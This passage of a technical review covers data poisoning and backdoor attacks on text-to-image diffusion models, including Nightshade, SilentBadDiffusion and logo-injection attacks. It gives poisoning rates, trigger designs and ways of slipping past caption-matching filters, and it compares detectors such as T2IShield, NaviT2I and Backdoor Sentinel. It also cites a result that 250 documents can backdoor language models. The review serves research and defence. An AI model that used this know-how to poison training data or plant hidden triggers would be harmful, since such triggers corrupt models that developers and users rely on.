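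In an image generator, the caption takes the place of the label. Pan and colleagues worked mainly with ImageNette, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, including garbage trucks. They stamped a black-and-white square on randomly chosen photographs of the other nine kinds and changed their captions to "A photo of a garbage truck". They did not stamp the photographs of real garbage trucks. They then fine-tuned the U-Net of Stable Diffusion v1.4 on the mixture with the ordinary denoising loss.

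After training on a set of photographs in which 10% were poisoned, the model generated 1,000 images from requests for a garbage truck. Of these, 54.0% showed the wrong object with a square, 19.4% showed a garbage truck with a square, and 26.1% showed a normal garbage truck. The trucks with squares are more surprising, because no training picture combined a garbage truck with a square.

Altogether, 73.4% of the outputs had the square. Pan and colleagues call this "trigger amplification", since research on classifiers uses "trigger" for the stamped pattern. In a text-to-image model, the trigger is the phrase "garbage truck", and the square is part of what the phrase produces. Pan and Yao sum up the finding as "Generation Is More Poisoned Than Training" in their conference slides, *Data Poison Diffusion Models*.

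Comparing 73.4% with the poisoning rate of 10% exaggerates the effect, because all the poisoned pictures share one caption. A fairer baseline, which Pan and colleagues use in their charts, is the share of pictures with that caption that have the square:

p_t = p · N_other / (p · N_other + N_target)

Here p is the poisoning rate among pictures of other objects, N_other is the number of those pictures, and N_target is the number of pictures of real garbage trucks. With ten equal classes and p = 10%, the share is 0.9 / 1.9, or about 47%. The square was therefore about 1.5 times as common in the outputs as in the training pictures with the same caption. The table gives this baseline, calculated from the formula, for two poisoning rates and two datasets. Caltech15 has fifteen classes of 200 pictures, and its target caption is for binoculars.

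| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Target-caption pictures with the square | Outputs: wrong object and square | Outputs: right object and square | All outputs with the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 5% | 31% | 33.8% | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| ImageNette | 10% | 47% | 54.0% | 19.4% | 73.4% |
| Caltech15 | 5% | 41% | 52.8% | 37.6% | 90.4% |
| Caltech15 | 10% | 58% | 69.6% | 24.4% | 94.0% |

On ImageNette, wrong objects were only slightly more common in the outputs than in the training pictures with the target caption. Most of the amplification came from outputs that correctly showed garbage trucks but added the square. The model seems to have learned the object and the square as separate features of the caption and could then combine them in new ways. Guidance probably adds to the effect, because it strengthens whatever distinguishes one prompt from others, and squares appeared only with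 this caption. Pan and colleagues found more amplification at higher guidance scales.

The mix of bad outputs depends on the poisoning rate. At 1%, when about 8% of the target caption's pictures had the square, most outputs with a square still showed the right object. From 5% upwards, wrong objects were more common. Pan and colleagues call this shift a "phase transition". Prompts for other objects were hardly affected. On ImageNette, the pictures generated from those prompts had an FID of 22.88 for the poisoned model and 22.91 for a model fine-tuned on clean data.

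Pan and colleagues also compared their method with BadT2I, which changes the training loss, using the 500 cat and dog pictures from that attack. The goal was to make prompts for one animal produce the other with a patch. With half the set poisoned, their method succeeded in 53% of outputs and BadT2I in 58%, with FIDs of 15.2 and 13.1 respectively. The comparison is rough because BadT2I also adds a special trigger to the prompt, but leaving the loss unchanged seems to weaken the attack without preventing it.

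The "castle walls" in the title refer to ways of using a poisoned generator to defend image classifiers. At low poisoning rates, most generated pictures with a square match their captions, so a classifier trained on them doesn't learn to associate the square with the wrong label. With 1% of ImageNette poisoned, training a classifier on generated pictures instead of the originals cut the attack's success rate from 87% to 0.7% and accuracy from 99.4% to 96.9%. At 5%, the attack still succeeded 56% of the time, so the method is unreliable for a defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate.

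### Concept sparsity

The garbage truck experiment shows how far the poisoning rate can differ between a whole dataset and a single caption. Suppose 100 of a dataset's 10,000 captions mention dragons. An attacker who adds 100 poisoned pairs with captions about dragons has poisoned about 1% of the dataset (100 of 10,100 samples), but half of the 200 dragon samples. If another 300 captions mention closely related creatures, which also teach the model what dragons look like, the attacker's share of that wider group is 20% (100 of 500).

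In *Nightshade*, published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) use "concept sparsity" to mean that each concept appears with only a small share of a dataset's pictures. They counted the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic's roughly 600 million pictures. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared in less than 0.04% of the captions. Even "dog" appeared in about 0.1%.

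They also counted captions with related words, judging relatedness by the distance between CLIP text embeddings. This raised the share of captions from 0.049% to 0.104% for "dragon" and from 0.024% to 0.93% for "neon". In their experiments, the wider count predicted an attack's success better than the count for the word alone. A rare word can still be difficult to poison if the dataset has many pictures of similar things.

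Because a single concept appears in only a small share of a dataset, poisoning it takes fewer samples than the dataset's size suggests, but the number can still be large. A concept that appears in 0.04% of 600 million pictures has 240,000 samples. If an attacker added 100 poisoned pairs, they would make up only about 0.04% of that concept's samples.

### How many samples Nightshade needs

Shan and colleagues first tried plain mislabelling, such as pairing pictures of cats with captions about dogs. They attacked 121 concepts (91 objects and 30 art styles) in two training situations.

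The first experiment used a latent diffusion model trained from scratch on 1 million captioned pictures, with an average of 2,260 related clean samples per concept. Adding 500 mislabelled pictures made the attack succeed 77% of the time, according to a CLIP classifier, and adding 1,000 raised this to 92%. These additions made up 18% and 31% of the concept's data when all related samples are counted.

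In the second, they continued training three pretrained models (Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd) on 100,000 random pictures from LAION-5B, plus the poisoned ones. About 750 mislabelled pictures gave a success rate of 85%, even though the models had already been trained on an average of 986,000 related pictures per concept.

Nightshade makes each poisoned sample more effective. Its captions concentrate on the chosen concept, and its pictures all push the model towards one clear alternative. Ordinary training pictures vary so much that their effects on the weights partly cancel out, while the poisoned ones reinforce each other. To keep the captions believable, the attacker starts with a real photograph x of a dog and looks for a faint change δ that brings its features close to those of a generated cat picture x_a:

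minimise ‖F(x + δ) − F(x_a)‖², while keeping δ hard to see

F is the image feature extractor of a text-to-image model. A person sees a correctly captioned image of a dog, but the model receives features resembling a cat's. This makes the effect easier to explain than the effect of Dai and colleagues' perturbation, which targeted CLIP's image encoder instead.

With 50 Nightshade samples, the success rate was roughly 70% to 80%. On SDXL, it was 85% with 100 samples and 96% with 200. When the attacker made the samples with one model and the developer trained another, 200 samples gave success rates of 72% to 90%.

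These figures measure failure to draw the requested concept. The CLIP classifier chose among 91 objects or 30 styles, and any answer other than the poisoned concept counted as a successful attack, whether or not the picture showed the attacker's alternative. The clean models failed this test less than 8% of the time, so poisoning caused most of the failures. The sample pictures show cats for dog prompts and cows for car prompts, but the percentages don't measure how often that happened.

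The 100 poisoned samples also made up a larger share of the relevant training data than the size of SDXL's original training set suggests. If "dog" is as common in the captions of the 100,000 new pictures as in LAION-Aesthetic, it appears in about 100 of them, so 100 poisoned samples make up half of the new data for that word. The paper's appendix gives the size of the update as 50,000 pictures, which would raise the share to two thirds. The experiments are therefore good evidence that an attacker can corrupt a model during an update, but they don't show that 100 pictures could do the same during SDXL's original training.

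### Spread to related words

Poisoning one word also damages others with similar meanings. Shan and colleagues poisoned concepts in SDXL, then prompted it for concepts whose text embeddings were increasingly far from those of the poisoned concepts.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | Failure rate, 100 samples | Failure rate, 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
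| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

A model poisoned on "dog" also failed on "puppy" and "husky", probably because the denoiser receives similar vectors for these words. Rewording the prompt is therefore a poor defence. The effect can also spread through associations that text embeddings don't capture well. Poisoning "fantasy art" changed the images for a prompt that named only Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist. When Shan and colleagues poisoned an art style with 200 samples, prompts naming artists known for that style failed more than 90% of the time.

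Poisoning many concepts at once can damage the whole model. With 250 concepts poisoned, SDXL's FID rose from 15.0 to 39.6, and images for untargeted prompts were visibly worse. With 500, the outputs looked close to random noise. But poisoning 250 concepts with 100 samples each takes 25,000 images, which would be a fifth of the training data if the update also had 100,000 clean ones. Producing that many would take many contributors or one very productive attacker.

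The effect of a single attack fades slowly. After using Nightshade to poison a concept in Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 samples, Shan and colleagues trained the model on 200,000 more clean pictures, and the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. Some of those pictures would have directly counteracted the attack, because Nightshade's trigger is an ordinary word that appears in clean captions. The patch in BadT2I also survived clean training, but its trigger didn't appear in the clean captions.

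### Why an ordinary word makes only a partial backdoor

Like a backdoor attack, Nightshade uses text-image pairs to link chosen words to a chosen output. But its trigger isn't hidden, and anyone who asks the poisoned model for a dog can see that something is wrong. Nightshade replaces what the model has learned about a word and also degrades its output for similar words.

Shan and colleagues offer Nightshade as a way for artists to deter companies from training on their work without permission. Obvious damage suits that purpose because it gives a company more reason to hesitate before scraping a website. People downloaded the program 250,000 times in its first five days.

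The choice of word also affects how many samples the attacker needs. No clean training images are captioned with a made-up word, so a single poisoned pair makes up 100% of its samples. The model still has to learn to give the word more weight than the rest of the prompt, which may take more than a few pairs. All else being equal, though, a hidden trigger of this kind should need fewer samples than an attack on a common word, provided the attacker can get it into the captions.

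### SilentBadDiffusion and a picture in pieces

A developer can screen for mislabelled pictures by checking whether each picture matches its caption. In Shan and colleagues' tests, such a filter caught 89% of the plainly mislabelled samples but only 47% of Nightshade's, and it wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. Attackers therefore have a reason to use accurate captions to avoid this check.

The SilentBadDiffusion attack, which Wang and colleagues presented at ICML in 2024, uses accurate captions. In their scenario, a copyright owner wants a company's model to reproduce a protected picture so that the owner can sue, but the company has kept the picture out of its training data.

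Suppose the protected picture shows a fox in a striped scarf, holding a paper lantern beside a stone well. The attacker uses other AI models to separate these elements and build new scenes around each one. One training picture might show the same scarf on a snowman, with a caption that mentions a striped scarf. Another might show the lantern on a boat. No single training picture closely resembles the protected one, but the model learns from them what each element looks like. The trigger is a prompt that lists all the elements, which sometimes makes the model combine them into something close to the protected picture.

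This attack is closer to a true backdoor than Nightshade is, because the trigger is a particular combination of ordinary phrases. In sample pictures, models trained on the poisoned data responded normally to other prompts. In the examples, the original Stable Diffusion v1.4 didn't reproduce the protected pictures, even from prompts that Wang and colleagues had optimised to produce them.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned v1.4 for 100 passes through each dataset and repeated the experiment with 20 protected pictures from each of two collections, one of Pokémon characters and one of images made with Midjourney, a commercial image generator. They counted an output as infringing if a copy-detection program gave it a similarity score above 0.5.

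| Poisoned share of the training set | Infringing outputs, Pokémon | Infringing outputs, Midjourney |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 17% |
| 10% | 33% | 48% |
| 15% | 37% | 55% |

The threshold comes from earlier research on copying and isn't a legal standard. Wang and colleagues scored a pair of images from the Getty Images lawsuit against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, at 0.47. They take this as support for their threshold, but by that threshold the pair would not have counted as infringing. The most similar poisoned training picture for each target scored 0.44 on average, so the claim that these pictures are clearly free of copyright problems is also uncertain.

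An attacker preparing a lawsuit doesn't need a high success rate. When 118 poisoned pictures were mixed with 60,000 clean ones (about 0.2%), an average of 1.13% of outputs counted as infringing. That rate is too low to control a model reliably, but the attacker can generate hundreds of pictures and keep the best match.

### Are stronger models easier to poison?

Wang and colleagues argue that better models are easier to backdoor because the attack relies on combining several elements in one picture, which better models do more reliably. They tested this by running the attack on five successive versions of Stable Diffusion, with 10% of the samples poisoned.

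| Version | Infringing outputs, Pokémon | Infringing outputs, Midjourney |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.6% | 18.1% |
| 1.2 | 13.4% | 32.5% |
| 1.3 | 31.0% | 44.6% |
| 1.4 | 32.9% | 47.6% |
| 1.5 | 31.4% | 45.5% |

The rise from version 1.1 to 1.3 is large and appears with both collections. After that, the differences are too small to rank the models with any confidence, since each average covers only 20 protected pictures. The five versions also differ mainly in how much further training they received, so these results don't show what happens with a larger network, a different text encoder or a transformer in place of the U-Net.

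Another experiment gives better support for the proposed mechanism, as it suggests that a model is more vulnerable to this attack when it is better at combining elements. Wang and colleagues added the separated elements of a few unprotected pictures to the training data to teach the model how such elements fit together. Four of these examples raised the rate of infringing outputs for Midjourney pictures from 48% to 70%, and six raised the rate for Pokémon from 33% to 66%.

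Results from two attacks don't support a general rule that stronger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. With 200 poisoned samples, Nightshade's success rate was 87% on Stable Diffusion 2 and 91% on SDXL, a small difference given that SDXL has three times as many weights. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that hides logos in training pictures. Its success rate was highest on SDXL with one dataset and on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 with another, and lowest on the newer FLUX with both. Jang, Choi and colleagues warn against comparing these rates directly because the models differ in architecture and resolution.

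### Logos without a trigger

In Silent Branding, the attacker edits a logo into the training pictures, for example on a bag or a wall, and leaves the captions unchanged. The trained model then adds the logo to its pictures even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Because this happens for any prompt, without a trigger, the attack is data poisoning but not a backdoor.

The attack works because the captions leave out something that appears in many pictures. In a preliminary test, Jang and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy, with captions that never mentioned it. The toy then appeared in every sample picture they show, including a campfire scene. Because no word in the captions corresponded to the toy, the model learned it as a normal part of pictures in general. The squares on Pan and colleagues' garbage trucks may have a similar explanation, except that the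 pattern there was typical only of pictures with one particular caption.

In their main experiments, Jang and colleagues assume an attacker who shares a poisoned dataset online for others to use in fine-tuning. They added eight invented logos, one at a time, to 3,000 Midjourney pictures and to a set of 78 tarot cards, then trained LoRA adapters for SDXL on the resulting datasets. When every Midjourney picture had the logo, 45% of the outputs did too. This fell to 26% when half the pictures were poisoned and 11% when a quarter were. They counted the logos with an automatic detector, and people agreed with it on 85% of the pictures in which it found one.

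These poisoning rates are realistic only for someone who supplies the whole dataset. Jang and colleagues made the attack far more efficient by adding a trigger. They put the logo only on pictures of backpacks, or tied it to the phrase "4K, high quality", which many users add to their prompts.

| Poisoned share of the training set | No trigger | "4K, high quality" | "backpack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | 6.5% | 8.5% |
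| 5% | – | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | – | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | – | – |
| 100% | 45.0% | – | – |

Poisoning 5% of the dataset with a trigger worked about as well as poisoning all of it without one. Concept sparsity predicts this, because logos placed only in backpack pictures can cover a large share of them, while the same number spread across every subject would be thinly distributed.

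The attack can also spread beyond the people who download the dataset. Jang and colleagues trained a second model on pictures generated by a poisoned one, and the second model also drew the logo.

### The clean-label attack of 2026

In "clean-label" poisoning, the labels, or here the captions, still match the pictures. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (CVPR 2026) describes a clean-label attack that adds nearly invisible noise to the pictures and rewrites the captions with particular synonyms and sentence structures. The combination of these synonyms and structures is the trigger, so a triggered prompt reads like an ordinary sentence. The paper reports high attack success, little effect on normal use, and resistance to common defences.

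It also describes the method as the first clean-label backdoor attack on text-to-image models. Whether it was first depends on how "clean-label backdoor" is defined. Nightshade had already paired perturbed photographs with matching captions, but used no hidden trigger. SilentBadDiffusion had both matching captions and a trigger prompt, so it has a good claim to have come first. The newer attack differs by hiding the trigger in the wording of a sentence instead of the objects the sentence lists.

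The noise has to be designed for a generator. Pan and colleagues tried an older clean-label method for image classifiers, which combines a stamped pattern with noise that disrupts the classifier. The diffusion model learned to draw the pattern but never drew the wrong object, because the captions were true and the noise had little effect on the denoiser.

### Does the number or the share of poisoned samples matter?

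Adding clean data offers some protection if an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the dataset, but if it depends on the number of poisoned samples, an attacker who can place 100 pictures threatens a huge dataset as much as a small one. Most experiments vary the poisoning rate in a dataset of fixed size, which changes the number and the share together. Wang and colleagues also varied the number of clean pictures. The table lists their results for Midjourney pictures in order of poisoned share.

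| Poisoned pictures | Clean pictures | Poisoned share | Infringing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 5,000 | 2.3% | 25.2% |
| 118 | 10,000 | 1.2% | 15.7% |
| 59 | 10,000 | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| 118 | 30,000 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| 36 | 10,000 | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| 118 | 60,000 | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.06% | 0% |

SilentBadDiffusion's success depends more on the share of poisoned pictures in the training data than on their number, and it falls steadily as that share falls. With 118 poisoned pictures, success drops from 25% to 1% as the clean set grows twelvefold. Attacks with 118 poisoned pictures among 30,000 and 36 among 10,000 had nearly equal shares and nearly equal results, though the first used more than three times as many poisoned pictures. Each model trained on every picture 100 times, so the larger clean sets didn't reduce how often it trained on the poisoned ones.

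An attack's success probably depends on the poisoned share of a concept's images rather than of the whole training set. Wang and colleagues added random clean pictures, which lowers both shares, so their results don't show which one matters. The logo experiments kept the poisoned share of the whole set at 25%, and the logo appeared in 10.5% of outputs without a trigger and 78.5% with "backpack" as the trigger.

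Shan and colleagues tested the effect of the poison's share within a concept more directly. They added clean pictures related to the poisoned concept to the training data of their from-scratch model, and measured how many Nightshade samples the attack needed for a 90% success rate. The number rose in proportion to the related clean data, averaging 2% of it. For a concept with 2,260 related pictures, that is about 45 samples. For one with 986,000, the average in the pretrained models' training data, it would be nearly 20,000. This extrapolates well beyond the experiment and may be wrong, but it suggests that poisoning a common word in a large model's original training takes far more than 100 pictures. It is much easier to poison a model when it is updated on a small dataset.

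By contrast, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest.

The type of trigger may explain part of the difference. Clean pictures of dogs teach an image model what "dog" should mean, so adding more of them makes the poison less effective. If a trigger never appears in the clean data, adding more of that data doesn't directly counteract the poison, so the number of poisoned samples could matter more than their share for image models too. Testing this would require a rare text trigger, a fixed number of poisoned pairs and a growing set of clean pictures, and none of these image experiments combined all three.

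## Detecting and removing backdoors, 2024 to 2026

A developer can remove poisoned samples before training, but someone who downloads a finished model has to change the prompts, monitor the model while it generates images, or repair its weights.

### Filtering the training data

The usual filter for web datasets checks whether each picture matches its caption. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes how the builders of LAION-5B started with about 50 billion captioned pictures, used CLIP to compare each picture's vector with its caption's, and dropped pairs whose cosine similarity was too low. The cutoff for the earlier LAION-400M was 0.281, according to *T-MARS* (2023).

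Shan and colleagues found in the Nightshade experiments that this works well against plain mislabelling. It should also catch BadT2I's object samples, which pair photographs of cats with captions about dogs.

Checking whether images match their captions can't catch a poisoned sample whose caption is accurate. A landscape image still matches its caption after a small patch is added to the corner, as does a backpack image with an added logo. SilentBadDiffusion's training images also match their captions.

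An attacker can also alter a picture to raise its CLIP score. Dai and colleagues perturbed their target pictures, raising the average score from below LAION-400M's cutoff to at least twice that of genuine pairs. A filter that also rejected suspiciously high scores might catch these samples.

Even without an attacker, a high CLIP score doesn't prove that a caption describes the picture. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) points out that CLIP is good at reading text in images, so a picture can score highly just because it contains the caption's words. The paper proposes scoring a mirror image of the picture, in which CLIP has trouble reading the text but can still recognise the objects.

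Relabelling the data doesn't expose poisoned examples if their labels are consistent with their content. Developers fine-tune image generators on preference data, which records which of two pictures is better for a prompt. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes an attack on this data. Blind relabelling of the poisoned pairs gave the intended label 92% of the time, so a consistency audit would have kept them.

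CLIP is trained on captioned pictures from the web, so its text encoder can be poisoned before anyone builds an image generator around it. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) found that after one pass through the data, CLIP could no longer distinguish poisoned pairs from clean ones. Its defence, SafeCLIP, therefore starts by training on pictures and captions separately. It then makes one pass through the pairs at a very low learning rate and treats only those with very high picture-caption similarity as safe. In *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) instead reassign captions to pictures using optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two sets with the least total mismatch. They report lower attack success and better classification than earlier defences. Neither method would stop Rickrolling,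 an attack that retrains a finished encoder.

### Changing the prompt

Most triggers in the early attacks are exact strings, so a small change to the prompt can disable them. In *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested a program that alters each prompt before it reaches the text encoder. The program replaces look-alike characters with Latin letters, may swap words for synonyms or translations, and then adds random spelling mistakes. For example, "beautiful car" might become "beautful car", from which the model still generates a car.

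Chew and colleagues explain the effect with the text vectors. After a Textual Inversion attack that tied "beautiful car" to a breed of dog, the vector for that phrase had moved next to the dog's. The vectors for close variants such as "beautiful automobile" had not moved there, so replacing the trigger with a variant restored the original meaning.

| Attack | Where the backdoor is | Trigger | ASR without defence | ASR with altered prompts |
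|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Text encoder | Two look-alikes for "o" | 100% | 0% |
| Textual Inversion | Text encoder's dictionary | "beautiful car", "[V]" | 100% | 0% |
| VillanDiffusion | Denoiser | "latte coffee" | 99% | 28% |
| VillanDiffusion | Denoiser | "mignneko" | 100% | 30% |

The defence worked less well against backdoors in the denoiser. VillanDiffusion leaves the text encoder unchanged, and a clean encoder may give a misspelled trigger nearly the same vectors as the correct spelling, so the denoiser still responds to it.

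The figures in the table are optimistic because Chew and colleagues chose different settings for different attacks, and for VillanDiffusion even for different triggers, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do. They left the search for a single set of settings to future work.

The evidence on image quality is also weak. FID, where lower is better, fell in every test, for example from 41.4 to 31.3 with Rickrolling. But FID measures only realism, and a picture can be realistic even if it leaves out what a misspelled word in the prompt described. A CLIP score against the original prompt would have been a better test.

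Simple synonym replacement seems to be a poor defence on its own. *PEPPER* (2025) found that backdoors often survive it but become less effective in long, detailed prompts. This is compatible with the results above, since only the "mignneko" test used synonyms and the others relied on changes to individual characters.

Changing the prompt takes little compute because it requires no extra images, although the translation step uses another model. Replacing look-alike characters is an especially easy defence against Rickrolling, but it could garble prompts written in Russian or Greek. The program alters every prompt without flagging any, so the user never learns that the model has a backdoor.

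### T2IShield: attention maps that look alike

Detectors that monitor the model during generation can warn the user of a problem. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, ECCV 2024) uses the denoiser's cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each token influences each part of the picture. In a normal prompt for a kite over a beach, the map for "kite" is strongest where the kite appears and the map for "beach" is strongest near the bottom. A trigger can make the other tokens' maps resemble its own, which Wang and colleagues call the "assimilation phenomenon". They attribute this to the trigger having to suppress the rest of the prompt to produce its target.

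The simpler of T2IShield's two tests measures how much the maps differ:

F = (1/L) · Σ ‖M⁽ⁱ⁾ − M̄‖

L is the number of tokens, M⁽ⁱ⁾ is the map for token i averaged over 50 denoising steps, and M̄ is the mean of all the maps. If F is below 2.5, the maps are unusually alike and the program flags the prompt. The other test, covariance discriminant analysis (CDA), compresses each map to 20 numbers and calculates how these vary together across the tokens. A classifier trained on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts then labels the result as one or the other.

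Wang and colleagues evaluated the simple test and CDA on triggers and targets that were not in the training data. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged prompts that contain a trigger) and recall (the share of triggered prompts that the method flags). On Rickrolling, a text-encoder backdoor, the simple test scored 95.0% and CDA 90.8%. On VillanDiffusion, a denoiser backdoor, the simple test scored 78.0% and CDA 86.9%.

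CDA does better on the harder attack but depends on examples of known attacks. When Wang and colleagues trained it on only one of the two attacks and tested it on the other, its F1 score was about 79% whichever attack they trained it on.

The calculations take about 10 milliseconds, excluding image generation. But the maps are averages over all 50 steps, so a service must nearly finish generating an image before it can reject the prompt.

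### NaviT2I: one prompt, step by step

Many backdoors change only a patch, an object or the style, and their triggers don't need to suppress the rest of the prompt. Zhai, Li and colleagues designed NaviT2I to detect these as well (*Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, ICCV 2025). It removes one token at a time and measures how much the network's internal activity changes.

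Suppose a model contains VillanDiffusion's "mignneko" backdoor, which makes it produce a picture of a hacker, and a user enters "a red kite over a beach mignneko". The program ignores common words such as "a" and "over". The tokenizer splits "mignneko" in two, which leaves five tokens to test: "red", "kite", "beach", "mign" and "neko".

NaviT2I runs a single denoising step on the full prompt. It then repeats that step five times from the same starting noise, each time with a blank token in place of one of the five. For each version c_k of the prompt c, it calculates

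V_k = δ(c, c_k) / ‖τ(c) − τ(c_k)‖,

where δ is the change in the denoiser's activations, averaged within each layer and added up over the layers. The denominator is the distance between the two text embeddings. Dividing by it keeps an important word from looking suspicious just because removing it changes the meaning of the prompt.

With invented numbers, the results might be 1.2 for "red", 1.0 for "kite", 0.8 for "beach", 9.0 for "mign" and 7.0 for "neko". The prompt's score is the largest value divided by the average of the values below the 75th percentile. Here, only the values for the three ordinary words fall below that percentile. They average 1.0, so the score is 9.0.

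The cutoff is the mean score of clean prompts plus 1.2 standard deviations. If the mean were 1.6 and the standard deviation 0.5, the cutoff would be 2.2, and the program would block the prompt before generating a picture. Without "mignneko", the same prompt would score about 1.3 and pass.

One step is often enough because the early steps determine most of a picture's content. When Zhai and colleagues switched between a clean and a triggered prompt during generation, the picture matched the prompt used in the early steps, even if the other prompt was used for more steps.

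NaviT2I was tested on eight backdoors in Stable Diffusion v1.4. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a random triggered prompt is scored as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would give 50%. UFID, an earlier detector, generates several pictures from variations of a prompt and flags the prompt if the pictures are too similar.

| Backdoor | Where it is | T2IShield (CDA) | UFID | NaviT2I |
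|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, whole prompt | Text encoder | 94.1% | 72.9% | 99.9% |
| Rickrolling, style | Text encoder | 80.2% | 69.1% | 99.8% |
| Textual Inversion | Text encoder's dictionary | 68.5% | 64.0% | 99.8% |
| VillanDiffusion, "kitty" | Denoiser | 92.6% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| VillanDiffusion, "mignneko" | Denoiser | 98.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| BadT2I patch, zero-width space | Denoiser | 62.1% | 47.6% | 97.0% |
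| BadT2I patch, sentence trigger | Denoiser | 70.7% | 62.4% | 89.7% |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | Denoiser | 57.8% | 42.7% | 85.5% |

The older detectors' performance depended more on the type of target than on the backdoor's location in the model. They did well on VillanDiffusion, which replaces the whole image, but had trouble with backdoors that targeted patches or objects. NaviT2I detected nearly all the text-encoder backdoors but was weaker on some denoiser backdoors.

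NaviT2I took 1.2 seconds per prompt on an RTX 3090 graphics card, compared with 7.4 for T2IShield and 33 for UFID. Longer prompts take longer to check because each additional meaningful word requires another denoising step.

False alarms are a bigger practical problem than these results indicate. If clean prompts' scores are normally distributed, an assumption behind NaviT2I's cutoff, about 11.5% of clean prompts will exceed the cutoff of 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. If ten of a service's 10,000 prompts were triggered, it would block about 1,150 clean prompts to catch at most ten attacks. Raising the cutoff would reduce false alarms but miss more triggers. The average accuracy of 89% comes from tests in which half the prompts were triggered, a far higher share than in normal use.

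### Dynamic Attention Analysis and Backdoor Sentinel

Later detectors measure how the generation changes from one step to the next. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracks the attention map of the end-of-text token, which comes after the last word and summarises the prompt. For clean prompts, this map changes faster than the average map during the early steps, as attention shifts to individual words, but for triggered prompts it tends to change more slowly.

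The simpler version of the method, DAA-I, adds up this difference over a few steps:

D = Σ_t [ ‖M_end(t+1) − M_end(t)‖ − average over other tokens of ‖M_i(t+1) − M_i(t)‖ ]

A low D is suspicious. DAA-S, the more elaborate version, also models how the maps influence each other by treating them as nodes in a network whose states change according to a differential equation.

Wang and colleagues trained six backdoors for each of five attacks. They used four of each six to set the detector's parameters and the other two to test it. One of the attacks, IBA, is triggered by sentence structure and comes from their own research group. The BadT2I backdoor in this test swaps objects, whereas the NaviT2I tests used patches.

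| Backdoor | Where it is | T2IShield (simple test), F1 | T2IShield, AUROC | DAA-S, F1 | DAA-S, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Text encoder | 96.9% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| IBA | Text encoder | 0.7% | 94.1% | 66.7% | 97.5% |
| VillanDiffusion | Denoiser | 80.0% | 88.9% | 96.5% | 99.5% |
| EvilEdit | Denoiser | 7.8% | 57.1% | 74.8% | 80.2% |
| BadT2I, object | Denoiser | 22.2% | 59.9% | 60.5% | 61.3% |

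DAA-S did little better than chance on the BadT2I object backdoor. Its F1 was 60.5%, while flagging every prompt would score 66.7% if half of them contained a trigger. NaviT2I's good results on BadT2I come only from patch backdoors, so they don't show whether it can detect the object backdoor.

DAA-I and DAA-S need only five or six denoising steps, so either can reject a prompt long before the image is finished. On an RTX 4090, DAA-I took 0.32 seconds per prompt and DAA-S took 0.41, compared with 3.2 for T2IShield.

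*Backdoor Sentinel* describes a detector for auditors who can't inspect a company's model. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, ask the company only for its noise predictions during generation. These predictions normally change smoothly, but a trigger can cause a jump. The detector measures the mean squared difference between neighbouring predictions:

TNC_t = MSE(ε̂_t, ε̂_{t−1})

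TNC stands for "temporal noise consistency", although a high value means low consistency. The auditor calculates the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of TNC_t at each step from 500 clean prompts. A prompt is then flagged if its TNC_t exceeds μ_t + k_t · σ_t at any step in the monitored period. The multiplier k_t ranges from 2.5 to 6. It is lowest where clean prompts vary most, which keeps the detector sensitive early in the generation and limits false alarms later.

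Wang and colleagues compared their detector with NaviT2I on five denoiser backdoors.

| Denoiser backdoor | NaviT2I, AUROC | Backdoor Sentinel, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 100% | 100% |
| BadT2I patch, zero-width space | 95.4% | 96.7% |
| BadT2I patch, sentence trigger | 85.8% | 95.8% |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful dog" | 74.8% | 80.4% |
| DreamBooth | 65.8% | 81.3% |

NaviT2I did poorly on DreamBooth, although it had scored 99.8% on Textual Inversion in the earlier test. Wang and colleagues found that the DreamBooth backdoor has little effect on the first steps and becomes visible later, after NaviT2I has stopped measuring. Relying on a single step makes NaviT2I fast, but it can miss backdoors that take effect later.

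The evaluation didn't include a text-encoder backdoor, and the method may not catch one. Rickrolling leaves the denoiser unmodified, and the denoiser draws an ordinary picture, so its predictions may change as smoothly as they do for any other prompt.

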